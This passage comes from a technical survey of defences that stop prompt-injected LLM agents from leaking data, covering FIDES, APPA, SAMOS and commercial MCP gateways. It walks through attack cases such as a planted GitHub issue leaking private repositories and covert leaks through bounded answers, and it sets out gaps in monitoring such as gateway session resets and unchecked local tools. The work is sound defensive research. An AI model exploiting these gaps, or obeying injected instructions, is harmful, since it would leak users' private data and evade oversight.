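(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (*i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>)

When an agent combines two inputs, the result is untrusted if either input is, and only people who could read both inputs may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has sent a question. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply.

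FIDES labels everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in the model's context, because the client can't determine which parts of the context shaped a sentence. This is cautious, since the reply might not mention sales at all.

### The two policies and their combinations

FIDES has two basic policies:

- The action policy allows a consequential call only if the context in which the model chose it, and every argument, is trusted.
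- The confidentiality policy allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

With the confidentiality policy alone, a prompt injection in a web page could still make the agent send an email, but only one containing data that the recipients may already read. The action policy alone lets the agent release secrets when the request comes from a trusted context. If an employee tells the agent to send the salary list to the accountant, she presumably means it. Security researchers call this robust declassification, meaning that someone with authority can release a secret but an attacker can't trigger the release.

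For their experiments, Costa and colleagues changed both policies. Their action policy checks only the context, not the arguments' labels. Their confidentiality policy also refuses messages that contain an untrusted link, because a link can carry data out. They combined the two policies in a permissive version, which requires only one to pass, and a restrictive version, which requires both. Of the 27 tools with a policy, 21 used only the action policy. Five, including the email and chat tools, used the permissive version, and the remaining tool, which adds people to a calendar event, used the restrictive one.

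The choice matters for the office agent. Here is what each option does with `send_email`, assuming that none of the messages contains a link:

| Email to a supplier | Permissive | Restrictive | Both original policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the agent to send a chart of a customer's payments | allow | refuse | refuse |
| An employee asks for a summary of a web page that the main model hasn't read | allow | allow | refuse |
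| The main model writes the email after reading a web page | allow | refuse | refuse |
| The main model writes it after reading a web page and a customer record | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Only the two original policies together meet both of the administrator's wishes. The permissive version lets any employee send customer records outside, and it lets text from a web page determine what an email says as long as the email contains nothing secret.

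### Variables keep the context clean

The FIDES client compares the label of each result with that of the context. If adding the result would make the context's label stricter, the client stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If every result went straight into the context, FIDES would block about as much work as an order rule. The FIDES model still sees any result that leaves the context's label unchanged, whereas CaMeL's main model sees no results.

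Suppose an employee asks the office agent to save a copy of Rossi's website, post a chart of Rossi's payments in the company chat, and invite a supplier to lunch. The request is trusted, and anyone may read it. `send_email` enforces both original policies, while `fetch_page` and `post_internal` enforce only the confidentiality policy. The labels in this table are those in the run with variables:

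| Call | Arguments | Result | With variables | Without variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_customer("Rossi")` | trusted, anyone | payments: trusted, staff; notes: untrusted, staff | allowed | allowed |
| `fetch_page(site)` | trusted, anyone | untrusted, anyone | allowed | refused |
| `make_chart(payments)` | trusted, staff | trusted, staff | allowed | allowed |
| `post_internal(chart)` | trusted, staff | trusted, staff | allowed | allowed |
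| `send_email(supplier, "Lunch on Friday?")` | trusted, anyone | untrusted, anyone | allowed | refused |

With variables, the context stays trusted and readable by anyone. Without them, the first call puts the customer's notes in the context, which makes it untrusted and staff-only, and every argument the model writes after that gets the same label. The client then refuses the web request because the address might contain customer data, and it refuses the lunch email under both policies.

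If the agent tried to attach the chart to the lunch email, the client would refuse in both runs, since the supplier isn't on the staff.

### Bounded answers from a separate model

FIDES gives the main model two tools for when its next step depends on a variable's contents. `inspect` copies the contents into the context, which then takes on their label. `query_llm` sends the variable to a separate model, like CaMeL's quarantined one, and stores the answer in a new variable.

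The main model can require the separate model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no or one item from a list, and the program then prevents any other output. Costa and colleagues add this form to the label. Forms that can carry more information rank higher, so a yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

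In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The separate model returns "yes", and the main model receives only that word. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without showing its contents to the main model.

The attacker may still control the answer. That matters little if the question is whether an email mentions a meeting, but a great deal if it is whether to pay a bill. A series of yes-or-no answers could also reveal a customer's phone number, as with CaMeL's failed programs, yet by the rules as described, the join of their labels would still be "yes or no". Limiting the number of questions per session would reduce this risk.

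FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means it tracks the data that goes into a call but not what an observer can infer from the call being made. An email sent only when a customer is in debt would therefore still reveal the debt. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stronger guarantee would forbid nearly every outward call after the agent had read a secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

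Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, policies without variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
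| o1, no protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, policies without variables | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an agent with policies but no variables when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. It completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. FIDES did worse than the agent without variables only on the travel tasks. Many of those need tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding the data only made the work harder.

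The researchers sorted the tasks by how much the agent has to read. In 26 of the 97, the agent can choose its calls without seeing any results. In another 51, a separate model has to process some text, but the sequence of calls is still fixed in advance. In the remaining 20, mostly banking and Slack tasks, the calls depend on what the agent finds. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the client then refuses to schedule a payment or change the user's details, which the designers count as intended behavior.

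In one task that got through, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Each transaction's description was hidden, but the amounts and dates were trusted. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious enough and changed the password without reading the description.

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected GPT-4o agent, 21 times with FIDES when its policies were off, and zero times when they were on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with policies on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. One of AgentDojo's checks, for instance, counts an attack as successful even if the policy blocks the call. The researchers also don't count attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as making it praise a certain hotel.

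The zero depends on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they had the attackers' list of targets in advance. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an administrator would have to guess which fields are dangerous. The tested policy also ignores arguments, so someone who edited a bill could still change the account number that the separate model extracts from it. CaMeL's policies do check arguments, which makes the two systems' results hard to compare.

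In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to compare information-flow control with their own system, which records the earlier events that may have influenced each call. They report that attacks succeeded about equally often under both, but the agent was substantially more useful under their system.

### FIDES in Microsoft's software

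Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May. A month later, Microsoft still described it as experimental and offered it only in Python. The developer sets limits on each tool, so the office's email tool might begin like this:

```
@tool(additional_properties={
    "accepts_untrusted": False,
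    "max_allowed_confidentiality": "public",
})
async def send_email(recipient: str, body: str) -> dict: ...
```

If the context is untrusted or contains anything above "public", the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. Developers can also turn off enforcement but keep label tracking on, to see what the framework would have blocked.

In the May announcement, output from unlabelled tools counted as trusted and public by default. By June it counted as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this failing closed, but the new default does so only for integrity, not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label `read_customer`, the framework treats customer records as public, and the limit on `send_email` won't stop the agent from emailing them. A developer can change this default, and probably should for an agent that handles private data.

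GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has an experimental version, which users have to switch on. It can stop the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. GitHub's server labels text from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and text from private ones "private" and "trusted". An agent that has read both kinds can't post to a public repository by itself. This is less restrictive than allowing only one repository per session, because a programmer can still compare two public projects.

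Treating everything in a private repository as trusted is lenient, since employees often paste in text from outside. Microsoft says the policies cover only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers.

### Why one untrusted read closes so many tools

Labels can only get stricter. Once the context is untrusted, it stays untrusted whatever else the agent reads, and every tool that requires a trusted context stays blocked. Microsoft lists this as a limitation of its framework, where the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the untrusted text.

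Variables delay the problem, but some tasks require the main model to read untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential call. Reading the email blocks all ten calls, so the user has to approve each one.

Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES and can ask the user to endorse the email instead. If the user agrees, the client relabels the email as trusted, and the agent completes all ten items without asking again. The main model also receives the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, and it has to explain why it needs to read a variable before reading it. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions.

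The researchers counted the interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every one. Endorsement is riskier than this assumption suggests, since a person who overlooks one hidden line in a long email has approved whatever the agent does as a result. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when asked to approve each command separately. Kolluri and colleagues left a similar shortcut for secrets out of Prudentia because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user has to decide about each call.

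They also object to the way earlier papers measured how much labels hinder an agent. Those papers compared a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before many actions, and labels can make some of those requests unnecessary. In the AgentDojo test, even basic label checks cut approval requests by up to a third without lowering the completion rate.

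### How APPA recovers from a refusal

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) shows the agent which steps could make a refused call possible. Its labels are much like those of FIDES, with a set of readers and a level of trust. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that reading more data cannot undo a refusal caused by the context's label, because reading can only remove readers or lower trust. Something else has to change, and an administrator must register each permitted change beforehand.

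APPA checks every call twice. Before the call, it works out what label the context would have afterwards. For example, if a tool would read a confidential legal file and email it to an outside lawyer in one step, APPA includes the file's declared label and refuses the call. Checking only the current label would let the call through, because the agent hasn't read anything secret yet. After a call, APPA checks what the tool returned before the model can read it. It also keeps a log of completed actions, so a rule can require one step before another or allow an email only once.

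When a call fails a check, APPA searches the registered options and lists those that apply:

| Route | What happens | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The agent reads the data and gives up the tools that the new label closes | only the labels themselves |
| Prerequisite | The agent first completes a required step, such as logging a legal check | the tool's report that the step succeeded |
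| Ruling | An authority approves this exact call | the authority's judgement |
| Sanitizer | A program replaces the data with a cleaned version | that it removes everything it should |
| Cast | A program assigns a label to data that had none | that the label is right |
| Branch with a fixed form | A temporary copy of the agent reads the data and returns a value in a preset form | that a false value would do little harm |
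| Branch with a sanitizer | A temporary copy reads the data, and a sanitizer cleans its answer | the sanitizer |

An employee might ask the office agent to check Rossi's website and, if the firm has moved, email a supplier to redirect a delivery. When the agent tries to fetch the page, APPA warns it that reading the page would block `send_email`. The agent instead opens a branch, a copy of itself that may return only yes or no. The copy reads the page, including any hidden instructions, and answers "yes". The program then discards the copy's conversation. If the administrator has decided to treat such answers as trusted, the main agent can send the email. The page's information about the move may be false, but nothing on the page could set the email's recipient or add text to the message.

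The agent has to open the branch before it reads the page, because a branch starts with the label of the main context and can't help once that context is untrusted. If a branch didn't inherit that label, an agent could get rid of any label by opening a branch. A branch also can't undo actions the copy has taken, such as sending a message.

### How far to trust each route

A fixed form gives only limited protection. APPA rejects free text but allows bounded numbers and lists, so an answer can still contain a phone number or a sentence encoded as a list of numbers. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers only the form of an answer, not its truth or secrecy, and leave the decision to trust it to whoever runs the system. An administrator would be wise to approve only particular forms, such as yes or no, instead of everything that passes the check.

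Like a text search, a sanitizer can miss a fact that is expressed in other words, so a customer record can still reveal it after names and amounts are removed. Using a sanitizer to copy out one known field is safer than using it to clean up free text.

Rulings can come from a fixed rule, a person or another language model. A tired person may approve anything, and the text under review may fool a model. APPA limits the damage by making each ruling cover one exact call and leave the label unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval. The administrator also sets in advance what each authority may approve. If nobody has permission to approve sending customer records outside, the agent can't get such a call through, whatever it argues.

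Casts supply missing labels for the output of tools that nobody has labelled. Microsoft's framework gives this output a default label, while APPA marks it "unknown" and lets it circulate until a check needs the label. The program then refuses the call unless a registered cast can supply one. APPA thus denies by default at the point where the data would do harm, and a company can start using it before labelling all its tools. A ceiling limits how lenient a cast's label can be, but a wrong label within that limit can still let a secret out.

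The log of completed actions has a weak point too. If an email goes out but the mail tool returns an unclear result, the email isn't logged as completed, and a rule that allows only one email could allow a second.

Each registered route is another decision that somebody can get wrong, and Karunanithi's arithmetic for labels also applies to routes. An administrator who registers twenty routes to reduce complaints may have weaker protection than one who registers three and reviews them carefully.

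### APPA's results

Kravchenko and colleagues ran two tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks about poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. Bench-Corp is their own set of 20 office scenarios. Half of the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data. The researchers built two versions of FIDES from Microsoft's framework for comparison, one that only checks labels and one that also hides untrusted text. These are the results for all models and prompts combined, in per cent:

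| Agent | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90.0 | 32.6 | 91.0 | 32.8 |
| APPA | 70.8 | 0 | 89.2 | 0 |
| FIDES, checks only | 66.4 | 14.4 | 40.5 | 31.7 |
| FIDES, checks and hiding | 47.4 | 8.6 | 41.0 | 31.2 |

No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 runs, though those runs repeat only 44 different tasks. On Bench-Corp, APPA completed almost as many tasks as an agent without any protection. A further test with Luna suggests that the recovery routes explain this result. APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks with all its routes, 56.5% without branches, and 35% when the agent could not carry out the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

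The comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence. FIDES stopped almost none of the Bench-Corp attacks because, as the researchers acknowledge, their policies for it lacked rules that the scenarios test, such as rules on exact recipients, the order of steps, and emails that may be sent only once. Some of this may reflect a real limit of Microsoft's framework, whose documentation describes three confidentiality levels but no reader lists. But the original FIDES design has reader lists, and Costa and colleagues note that it could also check a session's history.

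The researchers left out AgentDojo because its attacks no longer work on recent models. Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 unprotected runs, so finding no successful attacks with the defence on would not show that the defence works.

APPA's own policies also fit the tests closely. APPA completed all 180 runs of the email-sorting tasks under a policy that let the agent mark messages only as "normal" or "spam". This policy prevents any sender from getting a message marked "important", but an employee who relied on the agent to flag urgent messages would have to find them herself.

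## Gateways: enforcing flow rules on the traffic between agent and tools

CaMeL and FIDES work inside the program that runs the model. A company that buys its agents ready-made usually can't change that program, but it can often change the address the program uses to reach its tools. A gateway is a proxy at that address. It forwards or refuses each call, and it can withhold a result from the model. One gateway can serve many agents, whichever models they run.

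### SAMOS: labels on tools, taint on sessions

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that tracks the flow of information across MCP calls. Unlike FIDES, which labels each piece of data, SAMOS labels each tool, because labelling data in detail is hard at scale.

Every tool needs two annotations, each either "high" or "low". Read confidentiality is how confidential the tool's sources are, and write confidentiality is how confidential the places it writes to are. Five optional annotations list the network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries the tool needs. The developer writes the annotations, and the server sends them to the gateway with its list of tools. An administrator can add to or change them. SAMOS relies on the tools behaving as declared.

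Ntousakis works through the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The user has replaced GitHub's server address with the gateway's in Claude Desktop's configuration, and asks the agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository.

| Message from the client | Session before | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Connect and ask for the list of tools | none | opens a session, stores the annotations, returns the list |
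| `list_issues` on the public repository | untainted | forwards the call, marks the session low, returns the issues, including the planted one |
| `list_repositories` | low | depends on the tool's label |
| `get_file_contents` on a private repository | low | refuses, because a low session may not read high data |

The agent can still write to the public repository, but it has no private file to copy there. This block comes earlier than the one in GitHub Copilot CLI, which stops only the public post. Blocking the read keeps the private text out of the agent's context. But it also prevents a programmer who has opened a public issue from having the same agent consult private code, even if she never publishes anything.

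The thesis describes the call in the third message as part of the attack but omits its label. If the label is low, the names of private repositories enter the context and the agent can publish them, as it did in the original demonstration.

`get_file_contents` is also hard to label, because it reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis offers two remedies. The server can return a label with each result, so that the gateway decides after the tool has run but before the model sees the result. Or the developer can split the tool into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`, each with a fixed label. The split makes the rules easier to analyse, but `get_public_file` must refuse private repositories, or the model could use it to read private files under a public label.

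The thesis evaluates SAMOS only on this case. It includes no benchmark and does not measure delay or count how many harmless tasks SAMOS blocks. It claims that SAMOS preserves the server's original functionality, but the user's request in the example never needed a private repository.

Ntousakis names manual annotation as the main limitation, since it may not scale and different people may label the same tool differently. He also concedes that two levels may be too few. An abstract published by IBM Research describes a way to infer such labels from an agent's source code, deployment settings and runtime behaviour. Ntousakis's thesis sets no default for tools without annotations. A cautious gateway would treat such tools as reading secrets and writing to the public.

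### The office agent in SAMOS

The administrator could annotate her five tools like this:

| Tool | Read | Write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | low | low | any address |
| `read_customer` | high | high | customer database |
| `make_chart` | high | high | none |
| `post_internal` | high | high | chat server |
| `send_email` | low | low | mail server |

She also needs the opposite of the rule in the GitHub example, so that a session that has read high data can't use a tool that writes to a low destination. The thesis allows such policies but doesn't include this one. It also describes a new session as "low" in one place and "untainted" in another. Only "untainted" works here, because a session that starts low couldn't read a customer record unless the user had declared it high at the outset.

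With both rules in place, a session can combine records, charts and chat, or it can combine the web and email. This allows eight of the twenty pairs, the same eight as the simplest grouping in Power Platform, including `fetch_page` into `send_email`, which she forbade. SAMOS labels only confidentiality. In the GitHub case, the "low" label happens to serve as a warning that strangers may have written the text, but it can't stop that text from reaching another low tool.

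SAMOS lets administrators write policies that use the network annotations. To prevent the unwanted pair, the administrator could refuse any tool limited to the mail server once the session has used a tool that may contact any address. Ntousakis proposes using the annotations outside the gateway too, as restrictions on the container that each server runs in. `make_chart` would then have no network connection and could not send a chart anywhere by itself.

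### Prompts against a proxy

An easier approach would be to write the rules into the model's instructions. Uppala (2026) tested this in *Prompts Don't Protect* for the simpler question of which tools an agent may use at all. He built a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, a user claiming to be the CFO orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund.

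Each of three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received 71 to 182 tools, depending on the task, both permitted and forbidden, with no guidance. In the second, the prompt also named the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

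| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |

The proxy's design guarantees the zeros in its column. Forbidden tools aren't on the list the model chooses from, and if the model invents the name of one or copies it from an injected instruction, the proxy checks the call again and refuses it. The experiment therefore measures how far prompts fall short.

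The test also put prompt-based rules at a disadvantage, because the models had to call a tool on every task. In a second test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore looks much safer when it can refuse. But Llama, which had obeyed the prompt most often in the first test, nearly always called a tool in the second, though some of those calls may have been to permitted tools that didn't fit the request. An administrator can't easily predict how her model will behave, so it helps that a proxy doesn't depend on that prediction.

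The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to answer a request for the tool list, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while a model typically takes between half a second and thirty seconds to respond. Uppala measured the proxy's speed on a single local machine and makes no claim about heavy load. In a further 140 harmless requests, the proxy never refused a permitted call. On the same requests, compared with the rule in the prompt, the shorter tool list raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

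None of this tests a rule about flows. The office agent has permission for all five tools, so Uppala's proxy would list all five and allow the call that emails a customer's record. The case for putting the check outside the model still applies to flow rules. A gateway with a session record like SAMOS's could remove `send_email` from the list after a call to `read_customer`, but it would still have to check each call, since the model has already seen the tool's name.

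### Deployed controls that judge one call

Products already available to companies have the outside check but mostly lack the session record. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, and each policy permits or forbids an action. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that administrators can write policies in ordinary English, which the service converts into Cedar, Amazon's policy language. According to AWS, the gateway refuses any call that no policy matches, and a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit".

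The conditions in a policy can refer to the arguments of the current call and to the user's login token, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out. Its example lets a user named John process refunds below $500. By that description, a policy can't ask what the agent read earlier. The administrator can still use the token to keep tools apart. In this sketch, only an agent that logs in as "mail-agent" may send email:

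```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool__send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "mail-agent"
};
```

If she then writes no policy that lets "mail-agent" use `read_customer` or `fetch_page`, default deny blocks the agent from using either tool. This divides the tools between agents, with the same drawback as a Power Platform group.

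Google Cloud puts the check in its general permission system instead of a separate gateway. Its *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes how an administrator can write a policy that denies MCP tool calls based on whether the tool is marked as read-only or on the identity of the client making the call. The example policy blocks every tool not marked as read-only, so it treats an unannotated tool as one that writes.

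This is a sensible way to protect data from deletion, but it does little against leaks. In the office agent, the same rule would block `send_email` and `post_internal`. If `read_customer` and `fetch_page` were marked as read-only, it would allow both, and those two tools are enough for a leak.

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes a proxy for MCP. Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* explains that the proxy checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. A rule can allow or deny a tool by name, restrict file paths, reject arguments that match a pattern, and limit how often the agent calls the tool, but it has no field for specifying an earlier call. The last rule normally covers all remaining tools, and the guide includes one example that allows them and one that denies them. The proxy comes with four ready-made policies, ranging from "minimal", which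 allows everything, to "strict", which allows only listed tools.

The toolkit's draft specification, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), has a design principle called "zero-trust by default", under which an unknown agent starts with no access to tools. But the list of allowed tools starts empty, and an empty list allows every tool that isn't on the deny list. Until an administrator writes rules, the gateway therefore allows tools by default.

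The specification also requires the gateway to scan results for injected instructions, passwords, personal data and suspicious links. These scans check what a result contains rather than where it will go, so they can block data that the flow rules would allow. Email addresses count as personal data, and the gateway blocks matching results by default. Taken literally, the specification would stop `read_customer` from returning any record that contains an email address, even if the agent needs the record only to draw a chart.

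### GitHub's gateway: filtering what comes in, labelling what goes out

GitHub comes closest to naming both a source and a sink. GitHub Agentic Workflows run AI agents on chores such as sorting new issues, and the agents reach their tools through a gateway. Every item of data and every agent has a set of secrecy tags *S*, which record where private data came from, and a set of integrity tags *I*, which record how far to trust it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the rules for an agent *a* and a resource *r*:

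| Action | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| *a* reads *r* | *S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) | *I*(*a*) ⊆ *I*(*r*) |
| *a* writes to *r* | *S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*r*) | *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*) |

An agent may read private data only if it already has the matching secrecy tag, and it may then write only to places that also have that tag. Integrity rules work in the opposite direction, so the agent may read only data that is trustworthy enough and may not write to anything that requires more trust than the agent has. The program that compares the sets of tags doesn't depend on what the tags mean. A separate "guard" for each service assigns them, so adding Jira or Slack would require a new guard but no change to the rules.

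The integrity half is in use. The gateway ranks each issue, comment and pull request by its author and by whether a maintainer has accepted it:

- "merged" is for content that has become part of the project's main branch.
- "approved" is for content from owners, members and collaborators, and for everything in a private repository.
- "unapproved" is for content from outside contributors.
- "none" is for content from strangers.

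The workflow's author sets a minimum, and the gateway removes anything below it before the model sees the result. For public repositories the default minimum is "approved", according to GitHub's reference page. An issue planted by a stranger, like the one in the Invariant Labs demonstration, would rank as "none", so the agent would not read the instruction in it.

The same filter hides genuine bug reports filed by strangers, and handling those is much of a sorting agent's job. A maintainer can lower the minimum, or add a label that raises a single issue to "approved". Another label lowers an issue's level and takes precedence. Approving an issue by label is an endorsement like the one in Prudentia and carries the same risk. For private repositories the gateway applies no minimum by default, although outsiders' text can get into those too.

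The secrecy half is where source and sink meet. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the description published with the gateway's code, has one policy for servers that the agent reads from and another for servers that it writes to. With the surrounding settings removed, a pair looks like this:

```
"github":      { "allow-only": { "repos": ["office/records"],
                                 "min-integrity": "approved" } }
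"safeoutputs": { "write-sink": { "accept": ["private:office/records"] } }
```

The second line lets the output server accept writes from an agent that has read the private repository `office/records`. If the entry named a different repository, the labels would not match and the gateway should refuse the write. For an agent that may read all repositories, GitHub's table of matching settings gives the output server the entry `"*"`. According to the documentation of the gateway's label code on pkg.go.dev, this wildcard allows writes from agents with any secrecy. The reference page also lists "all" as the default set of repositories, so the secrecy rule is useful only if an administrator first narrows what the agent can read.

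It is unclear how much of this the workflows enforce. According to the gateway's own description, its guards enforce secrecy and integrity on every request. But GitHub Next writes that the workflows track secrecy without yet controlling it, so they can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. Perhaps the gateway has a feature that had not yet been switched on in the workflows. In July 2026 researchers at Noma Security used a planted public issue to make a workflow publish private data. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls that workflow misconfigured.

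| System | Can one rule name source and sink? | What a tool gets if no rule mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | by level (high or low), not by name | not specified |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | no, it judges one call | refusal |
| Google Cloud deny policy | no, it judges one call | refusal in the example policy, unless marked read-only |
| Microsoft's toolkit | no, it judges one call | permission if the allow list is empty or the last rule allows the rest |
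| GitHub's gateway | yes, for repositories and output servers, through matching tags | permission, since each server's tool filter starts at "all" |

The last entry comes from GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*. AgentCore has the most complete default deny but can't express a flow. The only product that can express a flow is permissive by default.

### What a gateway cannot see

A gateway has access to calls and results but not the model's context, so it can't be used to determine whether an email draws on an earlier customer record. SAMOS therefore treats everything after a read as affected by that read, as FIDES does when it doesn't use variables.

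That works only if the gateway's session matches the model's conversation. SAMOS starts a session whenever a client connects to a server. If the connection drops and the client reconnects, the gateway may treat this as a new, untainted session even though the customer's record is still in the model's context. Time limits could have the same effect, since GitHub's gateway ends a session after six hours by default and some agents work longer. A safer design would tie the taint to a conversation identifier, but the gateway would then depend on the client to send the correct one.

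Data can also enter the context without passing through the gateway. An employee may paste a customer's record into the chat. The model's provider may run a web search on its own servers, as Anthropic does. Some MCP traffic may also go unchecked, because Microsoft's proxy intercepts only tool calls and passes every other message through unchanged. Those other messages include requests for "resources", such as documents, which a client can read from an MCP server without calling a tool.

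Local tools are the largest gap in a gateway's coverage. A coding agent's shell and file reader are usually part of the client, so their calls never become network traffic that a gateway could inspect. Flow control in the client avoids this problem because, as Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* points out, the same logic covers shell commands, file operations and remote MCP servers.

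GitHub's gateway can narrow this gap by also running as a proxy for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, and applying the same filter to requests that a script makes directly. The proxy has to recognise about 25 patterns of web address, which somebody must keep up to date as GitHub's interface changes. During the setup steps that run before the agent starts, the proxy applies the minimum integrity level but not the list of blocked users, so a blocked person's text could still get into a file that the agent reads later. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes further layers that don't depend on MCP, including a network firewall with a list of permitted addresses and a stage where other code checks the agent's writes.

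An agent can also read large results without the gateway detecting it. GitHub's gateway stores any result above 512 kilobytes in a file and gives the agent the path. The agent opens the file with a local tool, so the gateway has to record the taint when it stores the file.

A second gateway causes a similar problem. Suppose the sales department runs one gateway for `read_customer` and the IT department runs another for `send_email`. When the agent reads a customer's data, the first gateway marks its session as secret, but the second has no record of this. The agent can then email the data even though both gateways are working as intended. Gateways could share their records. Microsoft's draft provides for a shared session store, but its session record holds an agent, a user, two times and a key for rate limits, with no field for what the agent has read.

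A gateway can enforce rules only on actions that pass through it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent enforcement for every action that goes "through" the gateway. The simplest remedy is to leave the agent no other route. The administrator can give the passwords for the tool servers to the gateway alone and block the agent's other network connections. An employee who puts the mail server's address back into the client's configuration then gets a login error.

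### Checking at each service as well

The other place for a check is the service that does the work, such as the customer database or the mail server. A service can check every request made to it, whether the agent used the gateway, a shell command or a second gateway. It also has information that a gateway has to infer or look up. For example, GitHub records which repositories are private, and the mail server has a list of the company's addresses.

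Uppala argues for a proxy instead of a prompt by pointing out that a database enforces the permissions on each row itself, so applications don't ask the query engine to respect them. The comparison supports checks in the service even more directly. Google Cloud's policy is an example of such a check, but its condition applies to MCP tool calls, so a command that reaches the same data through the ordinary interface would need a separate permission.

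A service can't enforce a flow rule on its own, because each request in a leak may be valid by itself, as in the GitHub demonstration. A mail server that receives two lines about lunch has no record of what the agent read beforehand. To apply the administrator's rule, the server would need each request to carry a label indicating what the agent had read, signed by a program the server trusts. Only the client or a gateway sees enough of the session to supply that label.

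Separate checks in each service are also harder to maintain. An administrator can change a rule once in a gateway, but if the database, the chat and the mail server each run their own checks, she has to change it three times, probably in three policy languages. A mistake in one leaves a hole that the others can't detect. Some sinks will never enforce the rules at all. When `fetch_page` sends a customer's phone number to an attacker's website, something on the company's side has to stop the request.

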